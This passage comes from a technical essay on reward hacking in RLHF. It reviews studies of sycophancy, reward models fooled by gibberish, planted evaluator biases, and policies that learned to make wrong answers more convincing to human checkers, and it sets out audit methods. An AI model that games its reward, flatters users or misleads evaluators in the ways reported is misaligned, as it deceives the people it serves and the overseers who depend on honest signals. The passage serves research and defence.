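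A reference policy that flatters in 95% of its answers is almost as hard to monitor. Best-of-16 would raise the share to practically 100%, but a batch alarm that counts flattery would need 59 consecutive flattering answers before the chance of the reference policy producing such a run fell below 5%.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this situation is common. The paper covers three open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The table shows three kinds of sycophancy before and after preference training. The earlier checkpoint had already been trained on example answers, so it corresponds to the reference policy.

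| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Indulges the user when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every comparison, the earlier checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the later one.

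However, the preference labels were probably biased. Yang and colleagues identified a direction in each model's internal activity associated with sycophancy. In all three models' preference data, the preferred responses scored higher along this direction than the rejected ones. Labels biased towards sycophancy can evidently leave its overall rate almost unchanged.

Raters' bias may also have entered earlier, because much of the first-stage data came from more advanced language models that had already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the developers of those models do not publish their training data in detail. If earlier raters taught one model to flatter and a second model learned from its answers, the second model's reference policy would inherit the flattery. The flattery would then look normal in any comparison with that reference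 policy.

The largest later increase in the study came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is meant to rely on checkable answers instead of preference labels. During this stage, which followed preference training, the rate at which OLMo 3 sided with the user's opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. An alarm that tracked this behaviour would have fired, but a developer who blamed the raters for the increase would probably have been wrong.

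### Two kinds of deference with different origins

Whether a fault appears as a shift also depends on the reference model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions, some of which came with a claim that a wrong answer was right. All the base models, which had learned only from general text, already deferred to such claims, and they gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when the user objected to an answer, base models mostly kept it, while every checkpoint with further training gave in more often than its base model.

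An alarm that compared a finished chatbot with its base model could therefore detect the second habit. But some of the checkpoints that gave in had been trained only on example answers, and developers normally use such a checkpoint as the reference policy. An alarm that compared the chatbot with that policy might miss even the second habit.

Yao and colleagues also show why the rate of changed answers is an unreliable measure of sycophancy. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the suggestion's influence is at least as large as the model's initial lead for its own answer, with both measured in log-odds. Suppose a suggestion shifts the log-odds by 2. A model whose own answer leads by 1 will switch, while one whose answer leads by 3 will not, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Further training often makes models firmer in their own answers, so a batch alarm that counts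 changed answers could show an improvement even when the user's influence has not changed.

### What survives of the claim

In the flattery example, the change in the policy is itself a covariate shift, because the mix of responses has changed but the correct preference between any two of them has not. The density alarm detects only this shift. But label error caused the shift, so density alarms can react to label error indirectly.

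The narrower claim from the two worlds with the same data still holds. An alarm does not show whether the policy has moved towards worse answers or better ones. The labels may also be biased even if no alarm fires, because the fault may be as common in the reference sample as in the policy's output. With per-response alarms, best-of-$n$ can also exploit a fairly common fault while most of the selected answers pass as normal.

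A developer can still use an alarm to limit the exploitation of label error. If the developer stops training when flattery reaches 20% of answers, it will not reach 56%, whatever the raters think of it. But a general alarm also stops improvements, and the developer has to choose the threshold without knowing whether it will mostly prevent improvements or problems like flattery.

A greater danger is that the developer treats every alarm as ordinary covariate shift and has the same raters label the new answers. Their labels would repeat the bias, so the retrained reward model would pass validation on the kind of answer that set off the alarm. The developer could then add those answers to the reference sample, and a flattery rate of 56% would no longer set off the alarm. To avoid this, someone has to judge the new answers by a standard other than the raters' preferences, especially since optimization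 can also make a policy better at misleading the people who rate it.

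## Sorting observed reward exploits by cause

Developers usually notice a reward exploit by its symptoms, such as answers that turn into lists or summaries that keep getting longer. The same symptom can come from learning error, if the reward model mispredicted what raters like, or from label error, if the raters liked something they should not have. Counting how often the feature occurs can help distinguish them, but someone other than the original raters also has to judge the feature itself.

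*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early version of this sorting, with three causes. Raters may systematically mislabel a group of examples, correctly labelled data may contain a misleading correlation, or the data may lack some kinds of text. The first is label error, and the other two lead to learning error.

### Counting the feature and asking other judges

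The procedure has three steps:

1. Count how often the feature appears in the responses that raters preferred and in those they rejected.
2. Count how often it appears in the policy's outputs before and after optimization.
3. Ask independent judges to compare responses that differ in this feature and in little else.

For the first step, the most useful number is the selection rate $s$. Among pairs in which only one response has the feature, it is the share in which that response won. If such pairs make up a share $D$ of the data, then

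$$\text{share in preferred} - \text{share in rejected} = D\,(2s - 1).$$

Equal shares therefore mean a selection rate of 50%, or no overall preference. If the feature becomes much more common during optimization, the results suggest a cause:

| Raters' labels | Independent judges | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No preference for the feature | Do not favour it | Learning error |
| Favour it | Do not favour it | Label error, or a feature that tended to accompany better answers |
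| Favour it | Favour it | A real improvement, or a bias that both groups share |

Comparing only the share of each label's examples that have a feature can be misleading when the feature is rare. Pang and colleagues trained a small network to recognize valid Sudoku grids from a million labelled examples. They labelled 500 invalid grids as valid and made sure that these were the only grids ending in 7. The feature then appeared in 0.1% of the grids labelled valid and in none of the others, a difference that looks negligible even though every grid ending in 7 was labelled valid.

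The network classified 99.3% of held-out examples correctly, yet it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. After reinforcement learning against the network's scores, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid.

### Lists and long summaries

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for exploits in policies trained on human preference data. In their chatbot task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred responses and the rejected ones. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists.

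The raters' selection rate for lists must have been close to 50%. If lists occur independently in the two responses of a pair, even a one-percentage-point difference between the shares would mean a selection rate of only 53%.

To see how strong a preference would explain the change, suppose the policy also began with 8% lists. Reaching 50% multiplies the odds of a list by 11.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, lists would need to score 1.2 points higher than other answers, and raters with that preference would choose them 77% of the time. The labels rule this out. But with $\beta = 0.05$, a lead of 0.12 points would be enough, and raters would choose lists only 53% of the time. So the counts suggest that the reward model extrapolated badly, but with a very weak KL penalty, a barely detectable preference could produce the same increase in lists.

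The ensemble provides further evidence, because its five reward models all learned from the same labels. Lists rose to roughly 50% of answers when the policy trained against any one of three of these models or against the ensemble, and evidently rose less with the other two. A preference in the labels should have affected all five about equally, so the outcome probably depended partly on how each network happened to generalize. But Eisenstein and colleagues report that all five models scored the lists as an improvement, so combining them did not help, and disagreement among them would not have reliably revealed the problem.

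For the summaries, by contrast, the labels did favour the direction in which the policy moved. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries and summaries that copied more from the original post. After training against the ensemble, average length and a measure of copying both doubled, and the policy's summaries became far longer than those raters had compared.

The raters may have been right to prefer slightly longer summaries, since a few more words can add an important fact to a very short summary. That doesn't imply that a summary twice as long is better still. If the raters were right, the failure resembles the earlier length example, in which every label was correct. But if they slightly overrated length, covariate shift and systematic label error both contributed.

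A third task rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with the source. With every member of the ensemble, the policies wrote shorter summaries that left out numbers, which removed the risk of getting one wrong. The reward may have measured consistency accurately. If the target is a useful summary, the error is in labelling consistency rather than usefulness, and $\tilde r$ differs systematically from $r^*$ even if every consistency label is correct.

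Eisenstein and colleagues also used two evaluators that together help separate the causes. One was a larger reward model trained on the same labels as the smaller ones. In some reinforcement learning runs, its scores fell while the training objective kept improving. Because the models learned from the same labels, this gap points to learning error.

The second evaluator, PaLM-2-Large, was not trained on those labels, and its judgments showed more over-optimization than the first evaluator's. The additional gap is harder to interpret because it could come from label error, from mistakes that the larger and smaller reward models shared, or from PaLM-2's own preferences.

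### Pairs that differ in one feature

Counts from natural data don't separate one feature from another, because an answer in list form may also be longer and better organized. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tried to isolate five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four public reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, scored the same pairs.

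People preferred the padded answer in 33.7% of the length pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models' choices on the jargon pairs conflicted with the human majority more than half the time, compared with about 49% if the choices were unrelated and made at the same rates. These pairs also produced the average correlations mentioned earlier, −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with the reward models' preferences.

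To find out where this gap came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response was structured as a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.64 points under the Bradley–Terry model. For jargon, the selection rate was 54.4%, a lead of 0.18 points. The five features do not all have the same explanation:

- **Length and vagueness.** These features had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the new judges' choices. The labels therefore don't explain why the reward models favoured them, which suggests learning error.
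- **Jargon.** Raters slightly favoured it in the training data, but people disliked it in the isolated pairs. The raters probably liked something that often came with jargon, such as expertise, and the reward models credited the jargon itself.
- **List structure.** The reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. The labels, the reward models and the new judges all agree, so either lists really do improve these answers or everyone shares the same bias.

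Agreement with the user is harder to classify, because people chose the more agreeable answer about half the time and the reward models did so slightly less often.

The labels contributed to the problem with jargon even if no rater made a mistake. Pang and colleagues showed how this can happen in a second Sudoku experiment, where every label was correct and the fault lay in the choice of examples. In 99.9% of the invalid examples, a number was repeated among the last nine, so the network could do very well by checking for repetition. During reinforcement learning, it gave grids without such a repetition an average score of about 0.98 out of 1, although 92.8% of them were invalid.

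Some of the gap between −0.12 and +0.36 may reflect different raters, because the people who judged the rewritten pairs had not labelled the training data. Some may also come from the pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models trained from different base models and reports that the base models' value biases persisted after controlling for the source and quantity of preference data, so the labels can't explain differences between reward models that learned from the same labels.

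A diagnosis of why a model overuses lists may also not carry over from one dataset to another. Raters favoured lists in the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, but not in the data that Eisenstein and colleagues used. A developer who sees the same overuse of lists in two projects may need to correct the reward model's generalization in one and question the raters' judgment in the other.

Fixing a reward model can change which exploits appear, even within one project. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model to correct the exploits it had identified, and the next policy's exploits were mostly different.

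### Why a majority vote is not the target reward

In these experiments, "human preference" means the majority vote of three people. One problem is noise. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. It was 85.7% for vagueness but only 71.9% for length and 74.1% for agreement with the user. Three people tossing coins would score 75%, or somewhat less if they could also vote for a tie, as these judges could. The average over many pairs may still be informative, but the majority vote on any single pair testing length or agreement with the user is weak evidence. Judged against these votes, a reward model that scored every answer by its true quality would often appear to be wrong.

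Shared bias is a more serious problem, because neither extra voters nor the agreement checks that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk discuss would remove it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' attempt to reduce flattery illustrates the difficulty. They fine-tuned the reward models on extra examples in which the more agreeable response always lost. The models then chose agreeable answers less often, but their disagreement with the human majority rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, a change well within sampling error. Even if the increase were real, it would be a failure only for a developer who wanted to match the majority, and a developer who wanted less flattery might consider the result a success.

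Language models can be worse judges of this feature than people. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which preferred the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who used these models for the third step of the procedure would have classified flattery as an improvement. Newer models may be less biased, but developers still have to check them for this bias.

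When a reward model disagrees with a human label, sometimes the model may be right and the label wrong. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) studied a reward model trained on 160,800 human comparisons and found that it disagreed with the raters on 26% of them. They also had GPT-4 label the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 86% of the comparisons where the reward model agreed with them both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of those where the reward model disagreed with them both times.

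Revel and colleagues partly blame noise in the labels. If they are right, some of the apparent learning error is the reward model not reproducing the raters' mistakes. But the reward model and GPT-4 could also share a bias.

### Gibberish with record scores

The cause of a few exploits is clear. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that public reward models would score highly. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on a leading benchmark. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5. Gibberish from two versions of the search averaged 33.6 and 43.8, and outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt 97.6% and 100% of the time, respectively.

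Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 26-point lead means that the reward model assigns the GPT-5 answer about a one in 200 billion chance of being preferred, which no plausible rater would agree with. Ordinary preference data presumably contain almost nothing like these strings, so learning error on novel inputs explains the lead without assuming that the raters were biased.

Random strings of tokens scored −3.4 on average, and none beat the GPT-5 answers, so novelty alone was not enough to earn a high score. The reward model scored most nonsense correctly, but optimization found the rare nonsense that it scored too highly. A reward model could therefore pass a robustness test on thousands of random unfamiliar inputs and still fail badly when a policy is optimized against it.

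The search also had no KL penalty, and the researchers designed it to go beyond natural language. Ordinary training is much less likely to reach such inputs, and a density alarm would probably catch them if it did. These attacks are therefore one extreme, where the inputs are very unfamiliar and the score is obviously wrong.

### Biases planted in the evaluator

At the other extreme, researchers give the evaluator a known bias. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on scores from a language model that graded answers against written criteria. A second judge added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They recorded the original score separately, so they could see when the policy began to gain more of the bonus while doing worse on the task.

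The policy trained directly on the judges' scores, with no reward model in between, so there was no learning error. Any gain from the bonus came from evaluator error the researchers had introduced.

The experiments covered four biases on two tasks, and the policy exploited six of the eight combinations. The table shows the training step at which exploitation began and, in brackets, an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio compares the odds of finding the feature in successful answers with the odds of finding it in unsuccessful ones.

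| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 68 (1.02) |
| A particular format | 301 (0.86) | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |

Exploitation began early when the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and much later when it appeared mostly in bad ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training initially reinforces features common to both along with real improvements. The pattern rests on only six runs, but it makes sense. It suggests that the earliest exploits may be the hardest to distinguish from progress.

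A planted bias could do substantial damage. The original model scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

In the two combinations that the policy did not exploit, the evaluator had a bias of the same size, but it did not show in the policy's outputs. The sorting procedure starts from a feature that has become more common, so it would have missed these biases. With longer training or a different policy, they might have become exploits too.

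In a related test with actual reward models, *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used a preference dataset biased towards responses containing the word "AI". The test compared responses that were nearly identical except for how often they used the word. Reward models trained on the biased data preferred the version with more mentions 62.6% to 96.8% of the time, even when the training method was meant to make them more robust. Reward models trained elsewhere preferred it only 12.9% to 30.3% of the time. Comparing reward models trained on different labels is an easy way to find a bias specific to one dataset, though it would miss a bias that the datasets share.

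### Cases with more than one cause

Most real exploits fall between these extremes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. They compared its judgments with the majority verdict of three stronger models. Before the policies were trained, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited answers in 10.3% of its medical judgments and 19.8% of its scientific ones. These errors occurred on the original policy's ordinary answers, so they did not depend on unfamiliar text.

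As training continued, the policy exploited the grader's weaknesses more. Among medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. But across 53,447 cases, the grader kept making the same kinds of error, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement, in similar proportions. This suggests that the policy mostly exploited weaknesses the grader already had, although it did so by changing its answers.

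A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, made far fewer of these errors, and their share did not grow. However, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained policy, while judges who assessed the answers as a whole preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. As with the summaries that left out numbers, the grader could be right about every criterion and still reward a worse answer.

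Sycophancy is the most important case that remains mixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions for which each gave the correct answer the highest score. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured agreement with it 24% to 63% of the time. Ignorance of the correct answer does not explain this failure, but the test does not show whether the raters had rewarded agreement or the models had overgeneralized from cases in which the user was right.

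The available label counts cannot settle this either. Sharma and colleagues included separate features for explicit and implicit agreement with the user in their analysis of human preferences. The estimated effects had a strong negative correlation, so increasing one and decreasing the other would fit the data about as well. The researchers warn that the individual estimates may be unreliable for this reason. Shapira and colleagues describe the evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy as mostly observational, and say it is often unclear how much of the increase comes from the learned reward and how much from the optimization algorithm.

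## What can detect label error

The label counts for sycophancy could not show whether raters were wrong to favour agreement. The labels would look the same whether that preference was useful or a shared mistake, so a developer needs evidence about quality from a source other than those labels.

That evidence usually consists of trusted labels. A trusted label is a judgment from a source, such as a specialist with no time limit or a program that checks the answer, whose errors the developer has reason to think differ from the ordinary raters' errors. The developer also chooses the target by choosing the source, so the companionship app and the medical reference service in the earlier example would probably send the same answers to different specialists.

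### Labelling a random sample

The developer samples two responses from the current policy for each of a random set of prompts and asks the trusted source which is better. Ordinary raters judge the same pairs, and the developer records the reward model's scores. If the reward model's rankings consistently differ from the ordinary raters' judgments, the model has a learning error. If the ordinary raters consistently disagree with the trusted source, the likely explanation is label error. Without the ordinary raters' judgments, the developer could find out that the reward model was wrong but couldn't tell which kind of error was responsible.

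The sample has to be random because a developer who gets labels only for responses that set off a density alarm will miss faults in responses that look ordinary. Extra labels on flagged responses are still useful, as long as the developer counts them separately.

Suppose the ordinary raters choose the flattering answer in 60% of the pairs where only one answer flatters the user. If the trusted source also chooses it 60% of the time, the raters' preference is sound by that standard. If the trusted source chooses it only 50% of the time, flattery adds nothing, and its lead of 0.4 points under $\tilde r$ is bias. To distinguish a win rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_0$, the developer needs about this many pairs:

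$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, the chance that the test rejects $p_0$ when the true rate is $p_0$. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance that the test rejects $p_0$ when the true rate is $p_1$. With $p_0 = 50\%$ and $p_1 = 60\%$, the developer needs 194 pairs, and rejects 50% if the flattering answer wins more than about 57% of them or fewer than about 43%.

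Smaller effects take far more labels to detect. Distinguishing a 70% win rate from 50% takes 47 pairs, but 55% takes 783 and 53% takes about 2,200.

Each of the 194 pairs must contain exactly one flattering answer. If 5% of the policy's answers flatter the user, 9.5% of random pairs qualify, so the developer has to search about 2,000 pairs to find 194. The trusted source needs to judge only those 194. Testing 20 features instead of one requires a stricter significance level to avoid false discoveries, which raises the number to about 370 pairs per feature.

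This test works only for features that someone has thought of. To find other faults, the trusted source can read random responses. If a fault occurs in 1% of the policy's responses, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example, although the source still has to recognize it.

### When the trusted source makes mistakes

An audit needs more pairs when the trusted source makes random mistakes. If flattering answers should win 60% of the time but the source flips 20% of its choices at random, those answers win only 56% of the time, and the developer needs 543 pairs instead of 194.

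A shared bias is worse because no sample size can correct it. Suppose flattery doesn't make answers any better, but the trusted source has half the ordinary raters' bias. It will choose flattering answers 55% of the time, and the developer will conclude that about half of the raters' preference is justified. If the trusted source is as biased as the raters, the audit will detect none of their bias.

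A second trusted source can help to measure how large the reward model's errors are. Suppose each source scores responses on the same scale as the reward model. Let $e$ be the reward model's error on a response, and let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the two sources' errors. The developer never sees $e$, but can subtract each source's score from the reward model's score, which gives $e - \eta_1$ and $e - \eta_2$. If the three errors are independent, then

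$$\begin{aligned}
\operatorname{Var}(e-\eta_1) &= \operatorname{Var}(e) + \operatorname{Var}(\eta_1),\\
\operatorname{Cov}(e-\eta_1,\; e-\eta_2) &= \operatorname{Var}(e).
\end{aligned}$$

With one source, the developer's estimate of the reward model's error variance also includes the source's error variance. If $\operatorname{Var}(e) = 1$ and $\operatorname{Var}(\eta_1) = 0.5$, the estimate is 1.5. With two sources, their separate mistakes average out and the estimate is 1. Afrin and Shihab call this the two-anchor construction in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. In their simulations, its estimate came within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625, however noisy the sources were.

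The construction fails if the sources share the reward model's bias, because the bias cancels in the subtraction, as it did among the five judges. If the shared bias contributes 1 to the variance of the reward model's error and the model's own mistakes contribute 0.05, the developer estimates the variance as 0.05 instead of 1.05.

Judges with independent errors may be hard to find for open-ended prompts, where developers most need them. Afrin and Shihab compared two automatic judges from different model families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If both judges had measured quality with independent errors, both correlations should have been positive. Afrin and Shihab recommend using sources that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

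They also used two sources to calculate an upper limit on the error that holds with a stated probability. With 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, the typical estimate was 0.017, but the safety margin added about 0.61, which made the limit useless. They calculated that shrinking the margin enough to make the limit useful would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

One source can be enough for a narrower question, such as how much more the reward model overrates flattering answers than others. A developer can compare the average of $e - \eta_1$ in the two groups. The source's mistakes average out if they are unrelated to flattery.

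### A length correction that passed its audit

Developers often audit a reward model on a fixed set of responses instead of the current policy's output. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how a correction can pass such an audit and still fail. They tested a published method for removing a preference for long answers. It fits a single curve relating reward to length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, this reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037.

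But best-of-$n$ compares only answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt from a small Llama model and measured the correlation within each set. The table shows the four recent reward models before and after the correction. The last column gives the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of the corrected model's chosen answers against the original's.

| Reward model | Correlation, open-ended prompts | Correlation, mathematics | Win rate |
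|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 → −0.099 | +0.030 → +0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | +0.134 → −0.065 | +0.022 → +0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | +0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → +0.134 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → +0.074 | 51.2% |

On open-ended prompts, three of the four had a stronger length bias than before, and all four now favoured short answers. On mathematics, all four had a stronger bias towards long answers. Only the fifth reward model, the oldest, had a weaker bias on both. The effects on quality were mostly small, although one model's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

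An invented example shows how this can happen. One prompt has answers of lengths 1 and 2, which both score 0. Another has answers of lengths 3 and 4, which both score 2. The reward model has no length bias within either prompt, but across all four answers the best-fitting slope is 0.8 points per unit of length. Subtracting this trend reduces the overall correlation to zero, but it also makes the shorter answer to each prompt score 0.8 points higher than the longer one, so best-of-$n$ will now always choose the shorter answer. The training loss doesn't determine each prompt's average score, so a correlation across prompts poorly predicts what optimization will do.

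Lamparth and colleagues also tested a method that estimates the length bias from long and short answers to the same prompt. It weakened the bias on open-ended prompts in all five reward models and improved the win rate in four of them.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that an audit on a fixed set of responses cannot distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, whatever statistic it uses and even if it includes the true quality of every response. In a simplified version of their proof, the reward is the sum of quality, length and confidence, and the correction removes length. If these features are normally distributed with variance 1 in the reference policy's output, the correction changes the optimized policy's average quality by $-\rho/\beta$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and quality in that output. With $\beta = 0.5$, average quality rises by one point if longer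 answers tend to be worse ($\rho = -0.5$) and falls by one point if they tend to be better ($\rho = 0.5$). The audit gives the same result in both cases because only the reference policy differs.

The same formula gives the change in average confidence, using the correlation between confidence and length. If short answers tend to be more confident, removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident. Lamparth and colleagues call this shift "bias substitution", although their definition also includes cases where the other bias weakens.

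### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues optimized Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, questions without answer choices | 56% | 52% | 41% |
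| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of confidence for correct answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty had its intended effect on length, and multiple-choice accuracy did not fall. But when the policy had to write its own answers, it was wrong more often and slightly more confident. Runs without a penalty stayed close to the original model's accuracy and confidence, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause these changes.

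Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence. The fall in accuracy is statistically significant, though the 95% interval for the strongest penalty is wide, from 29% to 52%. Their explanation is less certain, because confidence rose by only four points and they did not test whether the reward model had come to favour confident answers more in the policy's output. Whatever the cause, a developer who tracked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have recorded a success.

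This omission seems to be common. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases of this sort and found none that measured enough to show it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere. They recommend running best-of-$n$ or a short training run with the corrected reward model, then measuring the output's quality and at least its length, confidence and sycophancy. Trusted labels are used for the quality measurement.

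But auditing the policy's output can't replace auditing the training data. The output may not yet show a bias that the reward model has learned, like the two planted biases that never showed up in training. Trusted labels on a sample of the old pairs could reveal such a bias early and would also show which labels to correct.

### Fresh labels from the same raters

When the same raters label the policy's new responses to correct for covariate shift, they repeat their bias. They may also make more mistakes than before, because optimization can move the policy towards the responses they judge least accurately.

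Wen and colleagues measured this effect in the experiments where approval rose but correctness barely changed. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to check answers to questions about passages. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, roughly 15 minutes of reading, and the evaluators had three minutes. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

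The trusted labels came from slower and more thorough checks. Three to five people with no time limit decided the correct answer to each question about a passage, and the programs were run on an average of 34 tests each.

| Task and reward used in training | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
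| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the number of wrong outputs does not explain the increase. Carelessness does not explain it either, since the evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on the optimized model's programs. The optimized model wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

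The raters' error rate can rise even if they judge each answer exactly as before. Suppose they approve 20% of wrong answers with clumsy arguments and 80% of wrong answers with polished ones. If 35% of the policy's wrong answers are polished, the raters approve 41% of its wrong answers. If optimization raises the polished share to 75%, they approve 65%. An error rate measured on the reference policy's output therefore does not apply to the optimized policy.

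Using more raters makes this worse. If they judge independently, the majority of a large group will reject nearly all the clumsy answers and approve nearly all the polished ones. The majority approves 35% of wrong answers before optimization, fewer than a single rater would, but 75% afterwards, which is more than a single rater would.

There are serious doubts about how well these experiments represent ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that, during training, it cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the passages. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and had little to learn except how to sound correct. In the programming task, the code also truncated about a third of the problems.

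Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three settings, the one with the general reward model, using a newer language model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward exploitation disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations. The original researchers told them that limited information was a deliberate part of the design, although the original paper does not mention it.

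The human results still show that a policy can become much harder for the same people to evaluate, since the evaluators had the passages and yet approved more wrong answers. But they are weak evidence about how often this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. The danger is probably greatest on tasks where a correct answer is much harder to produce than a convincing one.

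### Retraining on 15,000 corrective pairs

Another possibility is to add labels that target the exploits directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, from October 2026, describes an attempt to do this for a clinical counselling chatbot. The original reward model was trained on about 30,000 examples based on psychologists' judgments. While a policy trained against it, a language model looked for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and found 20.

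The researchers then built about 15,000 new pairs from the policy's responses. In each pair, only the rejected response showed any of these habits. They added the pairs to the original data and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test labels hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they optimized a new policy against the retrained model, scores on an outside benchmark of counselling conversations again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The new policy's bad habits were mostly different from the first policy's.

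This is good evidence that correcting a list of known exploits may not prevent new ones. It is much weaker evidence about fresh human labels, because no person judged the new pairs. Preferred responses also had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so the new data could easily have preserved that model's other biases. The experiment does not show whether the new habits came from the psychologists' judgments or from how the reward model generalized. To find out, psychologists would have to judge the new policy's responses.

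Some habits would be hard for anyone to catch by comparing pairs. During training against the original reward model, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The researchers point out that one such reply is harmless but the repetition is a problem. The policy could become tiresome even if every label were correct, so a trusted source should also read batches of responses together.

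### Costs and blind spots

Developers can obtain outside evidence in several ways, which differ in what they cost and what they miss.

| Audit | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Specialists' time | Biases that experts share with ordinary raters |
| Tasks with checkable answers | Writing thorough checks | Biases that appear only in open-ended answers |
| Pairs that differ in one feature | Rewriting answers and judging them | Features that nobody listed |
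| Audit of rater conditions | Detailed records about raters | Biases that do not vary with conditions |

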